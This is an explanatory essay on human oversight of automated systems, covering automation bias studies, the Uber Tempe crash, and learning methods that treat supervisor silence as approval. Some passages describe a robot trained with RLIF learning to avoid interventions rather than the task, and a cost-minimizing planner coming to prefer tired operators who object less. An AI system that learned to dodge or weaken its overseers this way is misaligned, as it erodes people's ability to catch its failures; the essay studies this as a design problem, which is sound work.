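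Volunteers with the constant system caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the varying system caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught the faults very well whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this setting depended on having something else to do. People attended to the tasks that needed it, and a system that always behaved the same way didn't seem to. A safety driver officially has one main task, but the operator in Tempe also had a tablet that Uber had added and a television show she had put on herself.

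In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people perform with an automated aid that is usually right. They had 80 students do a simulated flight task that required responding to events on their gauges. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always correct.

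When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The researchers call these failures *errors of omission*, in which people miss a problem because the automated system did not point it out. Students also made *errors of commission* by following recommendations that the gauges contradicted, which they did about 65% of the time.

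Either error can give a robot a false approval. A supervisor who says yes to a bad proposal commits an error of commission, and one who stays silent during a failure commits an error of omission. The operator in the Tempe crash made an error of omission. The car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, and until about a second before impact, the operator was not looking for anything the car might have missed.

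### Fewer failures, fewer catches

The NTSB concluded from this research that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. Each look at the road takes a little effort, and looking up frequently is worth that effort if the car fails often. If the car fails once in thousands of miles, the operator finds nothing wrong on nearly every look and correctly learns that any single look is very unlikely to matter.

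In a hypothetical example, a car fails on 100 of every 1,000 trips, and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures. Engineers then reduce the failures to 20 per 1,000 trips. The supervisor may stay as attentive as before or relax and catch only 30%.

| Per 1,000 trips | Old car | Improved car, same attention | Improved car, less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 80% | 30% |
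| Overrides | 80 | 16 | 6 |
| Failures nobody stops | 20 | 4 | 14 |

If the supervisor had stayed as attentive, the improvement would have reduced unstopped failures from 20 to 4. With a relaxed supervisor, they fall only to 14, while overrides fall from 80 to 6. A learner that relies on overrides would estimate that the car is about 13 times as reliable as before, when it is five times as reliable.

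The number of failures the supervisor misses can increase even when the car improves. If the supervisor had caught 90 of the old car's 100 failures but only 8 of the improved car's 20, the number missed would rise from 10 to 12. This happens whenever the share of failures missed grows by a larger factor than the total number of failures shrinks.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared steady automation with varying automation, not rare failures with frequent ones. The NTSB cites an older book on vigilance for the effect of rarity itself. A recent experiment suggests that a few early failures do little to make people more watchful. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures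 were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how many errors they caught in the next seven figures. However, three examples may be too few, compared with 73 uneventful laps.

### Experts with real tasks

Students in a flight simulator have little at stake, so they may be more careless than people doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some support for this in research on AI systems that give people recommendations. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. (The count is approximate, since their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.)

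Five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but on tasks unlike their normal work. Three had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also had experts do realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier experiments may have come from participants who had no reason to review the recommendations properly.

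This is a serious objection to applying the older laboratory figures directly to professionals, but it gives more reason to trust their approvals than their silence. A doctor who reviews a recommendation has a specific case to consider and must give an answer. Uber's operator was also a trained employee doing her real job, but that job was to wait for something to go wrong, and most of the drive required no action from her.

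Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an AI. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

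The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it isn't the chance that an expert gives in to bad advice. If the AI was wrong in a quarter of the estimates, for example, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one in at least 28% of the cases with bad advice. But the AI may not have caused every change. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without help.

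Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found similar reversal rates, between 6% and 11%.

In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to supply the right number whenever they marked the AI's number as wrong. These workers flagged fewer numbers and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct numbers, so their overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work raised both *t* and *f* in the approval identity, because workers became more likely to approve both good and bad suggestions.

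An override can create work too. Uber's operators had to take control, press an icon on the tablet if they could, and later report the event to a supervisor. The experiment does not show that such duties discourage drivers from braking in an emergency. They could plausibly discourage the minor, optional interventions from which a robot would learn most of what it knows about its supervisor. (People can also tire of answering too many requests, a separate problem that affects users of coding agents.)

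Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Workers caught 82% of the errors that amounted to a misspelled number, but only 31% of those they couldn't recognize without understanding the reporting rules. More attention may not help much with the second kind. A supervisor's *f* therefore depends on the kind of failure, even when the supervisor is attentive. It is low for failures that are easy to see and may be high for subtle ones.

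### Cameras and shift limits

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. It also changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to remember an object's earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The software change was the most direct repair because it made the car less dependent on the operator.

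Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours. The NTSB welcomed the changes but reported no measurements of whether operators became more attentive. The new limits would not have prevented the Tempe crash, since the operator had been driving for less than an hour. When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline, which suggests that shorter spells can help with the vigilance decrement. Two hours is much longer than those spells, although watching real traffic is less monotonous than watching the pointer in his experiment.

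The new cars also had a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB again described how the system works but gave no figures on its effects. The chime could have sounded repeatedly in Tempe, where seven of the operator's glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. If it had sounded during the 26.5-second glance on the first lap, the operator might have put the phone away for the rest of the drive. The old camera recorded that glance, but nobody was watching the video, so the immediate alert is probably the more important part of the new system. The reports still help only if a supervisor reads them, and if most are trivial, that supervisor may become complacent too.

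A robot that learns from its supervisor could be designed to use the same camera to log silence as missing data whenever the operator is looking away. On the night of the crash, this would have removed about a third of the operator's silence, including the 26.5 seconds on North Mill Avenue. The remaining silence would be better evidence, although tracking a driver's gaze can't show whether the driver has understood what is ahead.

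## Two experiments in which feedback depended on the robot's past

Uber's operator missed a failure because she wasn't looking. People who watch every move can still mislead a robot, because they may judge an action partly by what the robot did before it. Two experiments tested this by having people supervise a learner whose performance the researchers had set in advance.

### The virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs avoided them by the shortest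 route.

After every step, participants rated the dog with a slider whose labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, and praise and treats on the other. The researchers coded the ratings from −50 to 50, with zero for "Do Nothing".

A program fixed all the dog's steps, so it learned nothing over its three trips. On the first two trips it behaved as participants had been led to expect. On the third, it took the detour for every participant. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that trip, which was the same for everyone.

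The mean rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The ratings for bad dogs differed significantly from those for the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. People therefore praised or punished the same step depending on the dog's record, but the experiment doesn't show that they treat a good dog differently from an alright one.

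Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but the trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain why one group praised a step that the other groups punished, because everyone had watched the same number of trips.

### Feedback as a comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people compare an action with what the learner currently tends to do. They model this with the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment):

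*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q* is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual. *V* is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from *s* onward. The advantage *A* is therefore how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 6 and the walk through the green 2, and a dog that starts on a route always finishes it. The advantage of starting the detour then depends on what the dog usually does:

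| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour (hypothetical) | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

If participants had rated purely by advantage, they would have given the alright dog about zero for doing the same thing again, but they punished it. Perhaps those who had already punished the detour twice expected the dog to have stopped taking it. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past, but weaker evidence that people rate by advantage.

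The researchers built a learning algorithm on the formula and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback instead. After each action it adjusts the actor's parameters *θ* by

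Δ*θ* = *α* · *f* · ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) / *π*(*s*, *a*)

Here *f* is the feedback, *α* sets the size of the adjustments, and *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the learner chooses action *a* in situation *s*. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇*π* makes the action more likely. Praise moves them in that direction, and punishment moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by *π* compensates for frequent actions receiving feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the learner converges to a local optimum, a way of behaving that no small change would improve.

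An older method called TAMER treats each rating as a measurement of how good the action is. In a test on a small wheeled robot, a trainer gave the robot a burst of rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. With TAMER, the robot then drove forward, because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst and so lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying was. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. COACH also learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the only trainer was one of the paper's authors.

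Feedback of this kind is useful for teaching. A trainer can praise a clumsy improvement, punish the same action once the learner can do better, and stop commenting on things it does reliably.

Advantage is a poor measure of competence for the same reason. *V* is the average of *Q* over the actions the learner chooses, so the average advantage of those actions is always zero. A dog that always takes the shortest route scores 10 − 10 = 0, and a dog that always walks through the green scores 2 − 2 = 0. If people rated purely by advantage, the ratings of any learner with settled habits would average about zero, however good it was. Ratings would tend to be positive while a learner was improving and negative while it was getting worse.

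This is also a problem for the convergence theorem for competence-aware systems, which assumes that people's response rates stay fixed. In the dog experiment, a different record over two trips was enough to change the response. Even if people eventually settle into a pattern, as the theorem's paper predicts, they could settle on a stricter standard for one robot than another.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the conclusion that an action may receive different feedback at different levels of competence. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) includes plots of feedback from 50 people, in which nearly identical behaviour received very different ratings at different times. The paper treats this as inconsistency. Either a shifting standard or carelessness could produce this pattern.

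### The robot arm at Yale

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could physically push a robot off course. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the hole of the same colour. The arm's planned path led to success in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. In the planned failures, the arm headed either for a hole of the wrong colour or for a spot outside the holes.

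The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the full bonus. Because the plan was fixed, the researchers knew whether the robot would have succeeded, even after a participant had grabbed its arm. An ordinary log of overrides lacks this information.

A *correction* in this experiment is an override in which the person also shows the robot what to do. A missed correction is a false approval, and a needless correction is a false refusal. The missed-correction rate is the share of planned failures that a participant left alone, and the needless-correction rate is the share of planned successes that a participant corrected. If silence counts as approval, these rates are *f* and 1 − *t* in the approval identity.

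Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot more. They predicted that its supervisors would step in later and miss more failures, and that people supervising the incompetent robot would make more needless corrections. They report the opposite on all three points:

| | Expected to be higher for | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
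| Failures left uncorrected | Competent robot | 11.27% | 2.81% |
| Successes corrected needlessly | Incompetent robot | 2.02% | 9.83% |
| Share of the path remaining at the correction (direct motions) | Incompetent robot | 4.6% | 14.2% |

The timing result held when the arm moved directly to its goal and when it exaggerated its motion to make the goal obvious, but not when it first moved towards the wrong holes. How easy the motion was to read had no significant effect on missed or needless corrections.

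The authors suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but may give an incompetent robot the "benefit of the doubt" and wait until it is clearly about to fail. This resembles the dog experiment, in which people were more generous to a learner with a bad record.

Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result, although supervisors of the incompetent robot had to correct three times as many failures. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. Without the first 32 trials, the reported rates of missed corrections were 8.2% for the incompetent robot and 0.8% for the competent one.

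A simple account of automation bias predicts that people let more failures through as a robot improves, and the reported rates contradict it. However, a robot that fails one time in four is not very reliable, and these participants had no other task. In the earlier flight-simulator experiments, people also caught faults well when monitoring was their only task. The simple account also leaves out needless corrections. If people become stricter as a robot improves, both *t* and *f* fall, and people may override the robot more than its failures justify.

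### Rates that do not add up

The reported reversal in missed corrections may be a labelling error, because the paper's figures conflict. Each supervisor of the incompetent robot saw 48 planned failures in 64 trials. Missing 11.27% of those failures leaves about 5.4 uncorrected, or 8.5% of all trials. Failures must therefore make up at least 8.5% of the trials that these supervisors left uncorrected, but the reported share is 4.10% for the incompetent robot and 7.08% for the competent one.

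The correction counts suggest the same problem. The incompetent robot's 30 supervisors saw 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. The reported rates imply about 1,290 corrections, but the appendix lists 1,411. Swapping the two missed-correction rates raises the expected number to 1,409. For the competent robot, the swap lowers the expected number from 608 to 567, which is closer to the 539 listed.

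Swapping the two robots' labels on the figures for missed corrections and for the share of failures among uncorrected trials would therefore remove most of the conflict. People would then have missed about 11% of the competent robot's failures and 3% of the incompetent robot's, as the authors expected and as automation bias predicts. This doesn't prove that anyone swapped the labels, but it makes the reported reversal a weak reason to reject automation bias.

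The result for needless corrections seems more reliable, because swapping those rates too would make the correction counts fit worse. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, summarize the earlier experiment as showing that people intervene earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. They don't mention missed corrections in that summary.

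The counts are also a good argument for using silence as a signal. Participants left 27% of the incompetent robot's trials uncorrected and 72% of the competent robot's, very close to the true success rates of 25% and 75%. Ranking the two robots by how often people left them alone would have put them in the correct order. The conditions were favourable, though, with attentive supervisors, failures that were easy to see and a bonus for success.

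### Silence as endorsement

A robot that learns from corrections also needs a rule for trials that nobody corrects. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can treat a lack of intervention as an endorsement of what the robot did. Some learning methods build this assumption into the score.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* examines RLIF, a method that trains a robot using its supervisor's interventions. The robot scores −1 at each moment the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, so it gets the highest possible score if the supervisor never intervenes. The paper's landing craft, trained on these scores alone, learned to avoid the ground. The paper proposes RIFT, which uses the same scores but also penalizes the robot for departing from its behaviour before this training. That earlier behaviour contained some useful information about landing, and with RIFT the craft learned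 to land.

RIFT also outperformed RLIF when the simulated supervisor randomly missed failures or intervened without cause. Random misses are easier to overcome than consistent ones because the supervisor catches the same kind of failure at other times. If a supervisor never notices a certain failure and the robot already behaved that way before training, RIFT has nothing to correct it with.

Suppose the Yale arm learned with RLIF and a supervisor let it put a red square in the blue hole. The arm's sensors took ten readings a second, and people typically stepped in after about 14 seconds, so an uncorrected trial would produce around 150 readings. Each would score 0, the same as in a successful placement. These scores would not discourage the arm from using the blue hole again, so the next supervisor would have to catch the same mistake.

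The mistake could also affect when a robot asks for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot that learns to ask for help when a person would intervene. If people regularly overlook a failure, such a robot would presumably learn not to ask for help with it.

A needless correction has the opposite effect. If a supervisor grabs the arm on its way to the right hole, that moment scores −1. Reinforcement learning passes part of that penalty back to the movements before it, so the arm becomes less likely to repeat a path that would have worked. If it stops using that path, it won't collect evidence that could show the correction was a mistake.

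Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than needless ones, because a person who corrects needlessly still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task. This is a good argument when a method learns from the movement the person demonstrates, but it doesn't apply when the method learns only from being interrupted, as with an emergency-stop button.

Other methods don't reward silence but can still multiply the effect of a needless correction. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that shows the supervisor where the robot is about to go. If the supervisor takes over, the method records that the human's action was better than the robot's at that moment and at several predicted later moments. One correction thus produces several training examples, and if it was needless, all of them may be wrong. Even a justified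 correction may not suit the later moments, so the paper recommends balancing the number of predicted moments against the accuracy of the labels. If the supervisor stays silent, the method records no preference, so a failure the supervisor misses isn't recorded as good behaviour, but the robot doesn't learn to avoid it either.

COACH also leaves its parameters unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback, which suits trainers who stop praising a skill once the learner has mastered it.

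For methods that do count silent trials as good examples, the damage depends on how often the robot fails as well as on how attentive the supervisor is. Suppose supervisors miss 5% of failures and never correct a success. Of the trials they leave alone, about 13% are failures if the robot succeeds 25% of the time, but fewer than 2% are failures if it succeeds 75% of the time. With equally attentive supervisors, silence is therefore a worse guide for the weaker robot. Wang and colleagues instead advise researchers to be warier of silence when the robot is highly competent. Their advice matches the reported shares of 7.08% and 4.10%, but these are among the figures whose labels may have been swapped.

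### The silence before a correction

Even when people correct a robot during a trial, they are silent for most of it. In the 2026 study of correction timing, which covered 3,585 corrections from 120 participants, many participants waited until the robot had almost finished. A robot arm can therefore travel most of the way to the wrong hole before anyone objects. A learning algorithm that treats silence as approval would count nearly all of that movement as good.

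Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, compare two ways of interpreting the moments before a person corrects a robot. The first, adapted from the MILE method for modelling when people intervene, labels every moment before a correction 0 and the correction itself 1. The second assumes that the robot's behaviour looked worse to the person with each moment leading up to the correction. The second better predicted when people would step in. But this analysis used only trials that someone corrected, so it can't reveal failures that everyone missed.

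People may also wait because they are judging a stretch of behaviour rather than a single action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers estimated how good each action was and found almost no difference between when people intervened and when they didn't. People tended to intervene when the robot had recently stopped making progress or started losing ground. Silence after a bad action may therefore mean only that the robot hasn't been stuck for long enough.

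The participants' corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained robot, so Q-OIL, the paper's learning method, uses them as suggestions about what to try. It adds a bonus to the actions people take when they intervene, but keeps a separate estimate based only on the reward for completing the task. The bonus matters less as interventions become rare. In simulation and on real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods.

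With this design, a failure that nobody corrects still earns no reward for completing the task, so a supervisor's silence isn't counted as success. But the robot needs a way to detect success that doesn't depend on whether the supervisor intervened. Cai and colleagues' method and RIFT are designed for settings where no such reward is available.

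## Office robots whose helpers are absent or mistaken

The Yale arm's supervisors were in the room for every trial, but a robot that carries messages around an office building has to ask for help from whoever is at their desk, and often nobody is. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) models this problem for a building at Carnegie Mellon University.

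The office robot sometimes loses track of where it is, for instance when a crowd interferes with its sensors. It can then ask the occupant of the nearest office. The occupant tells the robot where it is but not what to do, so the answer is information, not approval. But the occupant may not answer or may be wrong, and the same is true of a person whom a robot asks for permission.

### Availability and accuracy

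The model gives each person two numbers. *Availability*, *α*, is the chance that the person answers when the robot asks. *Accuracy*, *η*, is the chance that an answer is right:

*η* = *P*(right answer) / *α*

A helper who gives the right location in 63% of cases, a wrong one in 7% and no answer in 30% has an availability of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.90. Missing answers lower availability but not accuracy, so the robot can distinguish a helper who is often absent from one who is often wrong.

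Accuracy is less useful when the answer is yes or no. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time, a supervisor who approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the failures. A careful supervisor who correctly judges 95% of good requests and 95% of bad ones has the same accuracy but catches nearly all the failures. A designer who adapted the model to approvals would therefore need separate figures for good and bad requests, the *t* and *f* of the approval identity.

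The robot also receives a penalty for each answer, which represents the interruption. An unanswered question carries no penalty, because Rosenthal and colleagues assume that people are not bothered by requests they don't answer. They point out that this lets the robot take more chances on people who may not respond. The assumption is fair for an empty office but less so for an occupant who hears the robot and ignores it.

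### Learning who answers

The robot learns both numbers while it works. It keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each place it might be, and uses it to decide how much to change each person's estimates after a question. If nobody answers, it lowers the estimated availability of everyone it might have been asking, most of all for the person at the most likely location. If somebody answers, it raises the same estimates.

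Nobody tells the robot whether an answer was right, so it raises its estimate of a person's accuracy to the extent that the answer matches its own prior estimate of its location. If its sensors regularly mistake one corridor for another, it will rate an occupant who gives the correct location as inaccurate.

The robot sometimes tries a random action instead of following its plan, so that it also learns about people it would not otherwise ask. It recalculates the plan only when a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that someone's record differs from what the plan assumed.

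The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulation with five locations. The robot starts at location 1 and finishes at location 4, where it loses 10 points, or at location 5, where it gains 10. On the way it passes through location 2 or 3 without knowing which. The move that leads from 2 to the good ending leads from 3 to the bad one, so the robot has good reason to ask. A person at each of these two locations can answer, and the robot loses one point for each answer. In the first test, the person at location 2 answered 70% of the time and the person at location 3 answered 40% of the time, and their answers were always right.

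The robot initially assumed that neither helper would ever answer. Over 5,000 runs, its estimates of how likely each was to answer reached 67% and 41%. It recalculated its plan 20 to 30 times, whereas earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million recalculations on problems of similar size.

A robot that never tried random actions learned very slowly. Its initial plan didn't include asking because it was based on the assumption that nobody would answer, so the robot hardly ever collected the evidence that would have corrected this assumption. It still earned more on average than the robot that experimented (4.7 points against 3.0), because experimenting lowered the second robot's score. Rosenthal and colleagues nevertheless prefer their algorithm, since the robot that never experimented earned very little when it first chose the path with the less available person.

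They state two limits. One is that a lost robot can't identify who failed to answer it. If one person always answers and another never does, the algorithm still attributes some of the second person's absences to the first, and its estimates may never reach the true values. In the test, the higher estimate was slightly too low and the lower one slightly too high, which is consistent with this error, although differences of one and three percentage points could also be chance. A delivery robot that sends requests to a team of supervisors could make the same mistake if its log attributed every unanswered request to whoever was officially on duty.

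The other limit is that repeating a question doesn't help. A robot can average out sensor noise by taking more readings, but a person who is asked again will give the same answer or still be out. If a sensor is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three readings is right about 90% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time is no more accurate after being asked three times. When nobody responds, the model therefore has the robot choose the best action that doesn't involve asking. A log of requests can mislead in the same way, because 40 unanswered requests may all come from a single absence.

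### When office workers help

Rosenthal and colleagues also gathered availability data from 78 offices in their building. Several occupants were willing to help a robot, but their work schedules limited when they could, and those who were free were not always near where the robot needed help. On a map of part of the building with 37 offices, the planner chose a longer route that passed more people who were likely to be in. The researchers conclude that this would increase the number of successful trips, which is plausible, but they do not report how many trips the robot completed.

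People who are in their offices may still be unwilling to help. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied a robot without arms that needs someone to press the elevator buttons. They asked 50 people when they would be willing to leave their desks to help it. Willingness depended on whether the person was in a meeting, how often the robot had asked in the past week, and how recently it had asked. People were also less willing after a wasted trip. If they had walked to the elevator and found somebody else already there, 47% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody else had been there. The questions were hypothetical, and people may be more or less patient with a real robot.

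The resulting model has separate terms for whether a person is present, busy, knows how to help and is willing to help. Willingness depends on the robot's past requests, so a robot that asks the same obliging person too often can cause some of the unanswered requests it records.

The availability of helpers also changed during the field trials. An observational study had found that someone used the elevator about every five minutes on one floor and every ten on another. When the robot first started waiting at the elevator, it found help in about one minute on average over 66 tasks, because people were curious and followed it around. By the second phase the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone in an office. An estimate of availability from the first phase would have been too high for the second.

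### Three ways to count an unanswered request

Suppose a delivery robot asks its supervisor for permission 100 times. The supervisor answers 60 requests, approving 54 and refusing six, and the other 40 get no response. The approval rate depends on what the designer does with those 40:

| Silence counts as | Calculation | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54 / 100 | 54% |
| Missing data (dropped) | 54 / 60 | 90% |
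| Approval | 94 / 100 | 94% |

The robot and the supervisor behaved the same way in all three rows. In the first row, the supervisor seems to distrust the robot, and the robot would keep asking. In the third, the robot looks nearly ready to stop asking.

If the supervisor had answered every request, the approval rate would have been between 54% and 94%, the rates we get by counting every silence as a refusal or as an approval. Counting silence as refusal is the cautious choice when the robot has to decide immediately whether to go through a door, since it shouldn't treat the supervisor's absence as permission. But the same rule gives a poor estimate of what the supervisor thinks, because it records refusals that nobody made. A designer can have the robot wait when it gets no answer and still log the answer as missing rather than as a refusal.

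Dropping the unanswered requests is what the accuracy formula does when it divides by availability. It gives the right approval rate if the supervisor's silence has nothing to do with what the answer would have been. Let *u* be the share of all requests that the supervisor would approve if they answered every one. Let *r*₁ be the chance that they answer a request they would approve, and *r*₀ the chance that they answer one they would refuse. The approval rate among answered requests is then

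*u*·*r*₁ / (*u*·*r*₁ + (1 − *u*)·*r*₀)

If *r*₁ equals *r*₀, the two cancel and the result is *u*. They are roughly equal when the supervisor misses requests because of a weekly meeting or a flat phone battery, provided the robot asks about the same kinds of doors at those times as at others.

Suppose the supervisor answers easy requests at once and puts off the doubtful ones, and would have approved only half of the 40 they never got to. The true approval rate is then 74%, and leaving out the unanswered requests overstates it by 16 points. In the formula, the supervisor answered 73% of the requests they would approve (54 of 74) and 23% of those they would refuse (6 of 26). The error can also go the other way. A supervisor who ignores routine requests and replies only when something looks wrong might have approved all 40. The true rate would then be 94%, and leaving out the unanswered requests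 would understate it by 4 points.

Collecting more requests doesn't help, because the error consistently runs in one direction, but sorting them by situation sometimes does. If the supervisor works days and the 40 unanswered requests all came at night, 90% is a sound estimate for daytime, but there is no estimate for the night. A robot that reported one figure for both would be applying its daytime record to night conditions such as dark corridors and locked doors. If the supervisor answered at least some requests at night, and chose them without regard to how risky they looked, the robot could calculate a rate for each period and combine the two in the right proportions.

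A designer who doesn't know why the supervisor didn't answer can ask them about a random sample of the unanswered requests. If the supervisor would have approved five out of ten, the best estimate for all 40 is 20, which gives an overall rate of 74%. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it doesn't depend on guessing why the supervisor was silent.

### Operators whose condition changes

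A single availability figure implies that a supervisor's absences are random. In a fleet of delivery vehicles, the control room may have information about why an operator is unavailable, such as that they are helping another vehicle or have a poor connection. The *contextual competence-aware system* of Mahmud and colleagues adds this information to the original competence-aware system. It gives each operator a *state*, such as tired, busy or available, and includes shared circumstances such as the weather, the time of day and how many other vehicles are requesting help.

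The feedback profile, the penalty for using human help and the predicted outcome when the human takes over can then differ from one operator state to another. The model also predicts how these states will change, which can depend on the robot's actions. For example, entering a hazardous area might trigger an alert that brings an operator back to the screen. The planner uses these predictions to try to meet the right operator in the right state.

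Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the difference with an icy road. A robot can cross ice beside water to reach a destination worth 100 points, or take a safe route to one worth 10. It must not enter the water. The robot would probably slide in, and so would an apprentice operator, but an expert can drive on ice. On each trip, the operator on duty is equally likely to be an expert or an apprentice.

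The original competence-aware system can't distinguish an apprentice from an expert. It learns that the operator succeeds on ice about half the time, an average that describes neither of them, and since falling into the water is forbidden, it always takes the safe route. The contextual system takes the safe route with an apprentice, but with an expert it heads for the better destination along the route that requires the least human driving. The original system therefore earns 90 fewer points every time an expert is available.

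In a simulation of a camera drone, the original system ended up at its correct level of autonomy in 78% of cases and the contextual system in 100%. The contextual system also had the higher total score, 188 against 116, mainly because it used less human help, at a cost of 24 compared with 144. Its score for the photography itself was lower, 213 against 260. In a second simulation, of delivery vehicles, the contextual system had the lower average cost on all eight routes, and the original system asked its operators for help about twice as often.

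The convergence guarantee still holds if responses follow one fixed distribution for each operator state, so an operator can get worse during a shift without violating the guarantee's conditions. But if operators miss failures when they are tired, the system learns how often they object in that state but not how often they should.

The model also assumes that the system always correctly detects the operator's state. Software can easily detect that an operator is on another call. Tiredness is harder to detect, and an operator too tired to notice a hazard may not report being tired.

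### When the planner prefers a tired operator

A planner that minimizes costs may come to select tired operators if they override less. Suppose a car can pass obstructions only under supervision, because nobody has yet allowed it to do so alone. As in the earlier cost example, the failure rate is 20%, and the costs are 1 for watching, 10 for an override and 100 for a failure. The alert operator overrides 20% of attempts, like the vigilant supervisor in that example, and the tired operator overrides 2%, like the inattentive supervisor.

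The planner calculates the expected cost of an attempt as

*C* = *w* + *o*·(*c* + *H*) + (1 − *o*)·*R*

Here *w* is the cost of watching, *o* is the operator's override rate and *c* is the cost of an override. *H* is the expected cost of what follows when the human takes over, and *R* is the expected cost of letting the car carry on. Collecting the terms that contain *o* gives

*C* = *w* + *R* + *o*·(*c* + *H* − *R*)

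If *R* is smaller than *c* + *H*, every additional override makes the attempt look more expensive, and the planner prefers whichever operator objects less. *R* comes from the domain model's estimate of how often the car fails. If takeovers always go well, so that *H* is zero, the break-even point is an estimated failure rate of 10%:

| Failure rate in the domain model | Calculated cost, alert operator | Calculated cost, tired operator | Planner prefers |
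|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 1.2 | Tired |
| 5% | 7.0 | 6.1 | Tired |
| 10% | 11.0 | 11.0 | Neither |
| 20% (correct) | 19.0 | 20.8 | Alert |

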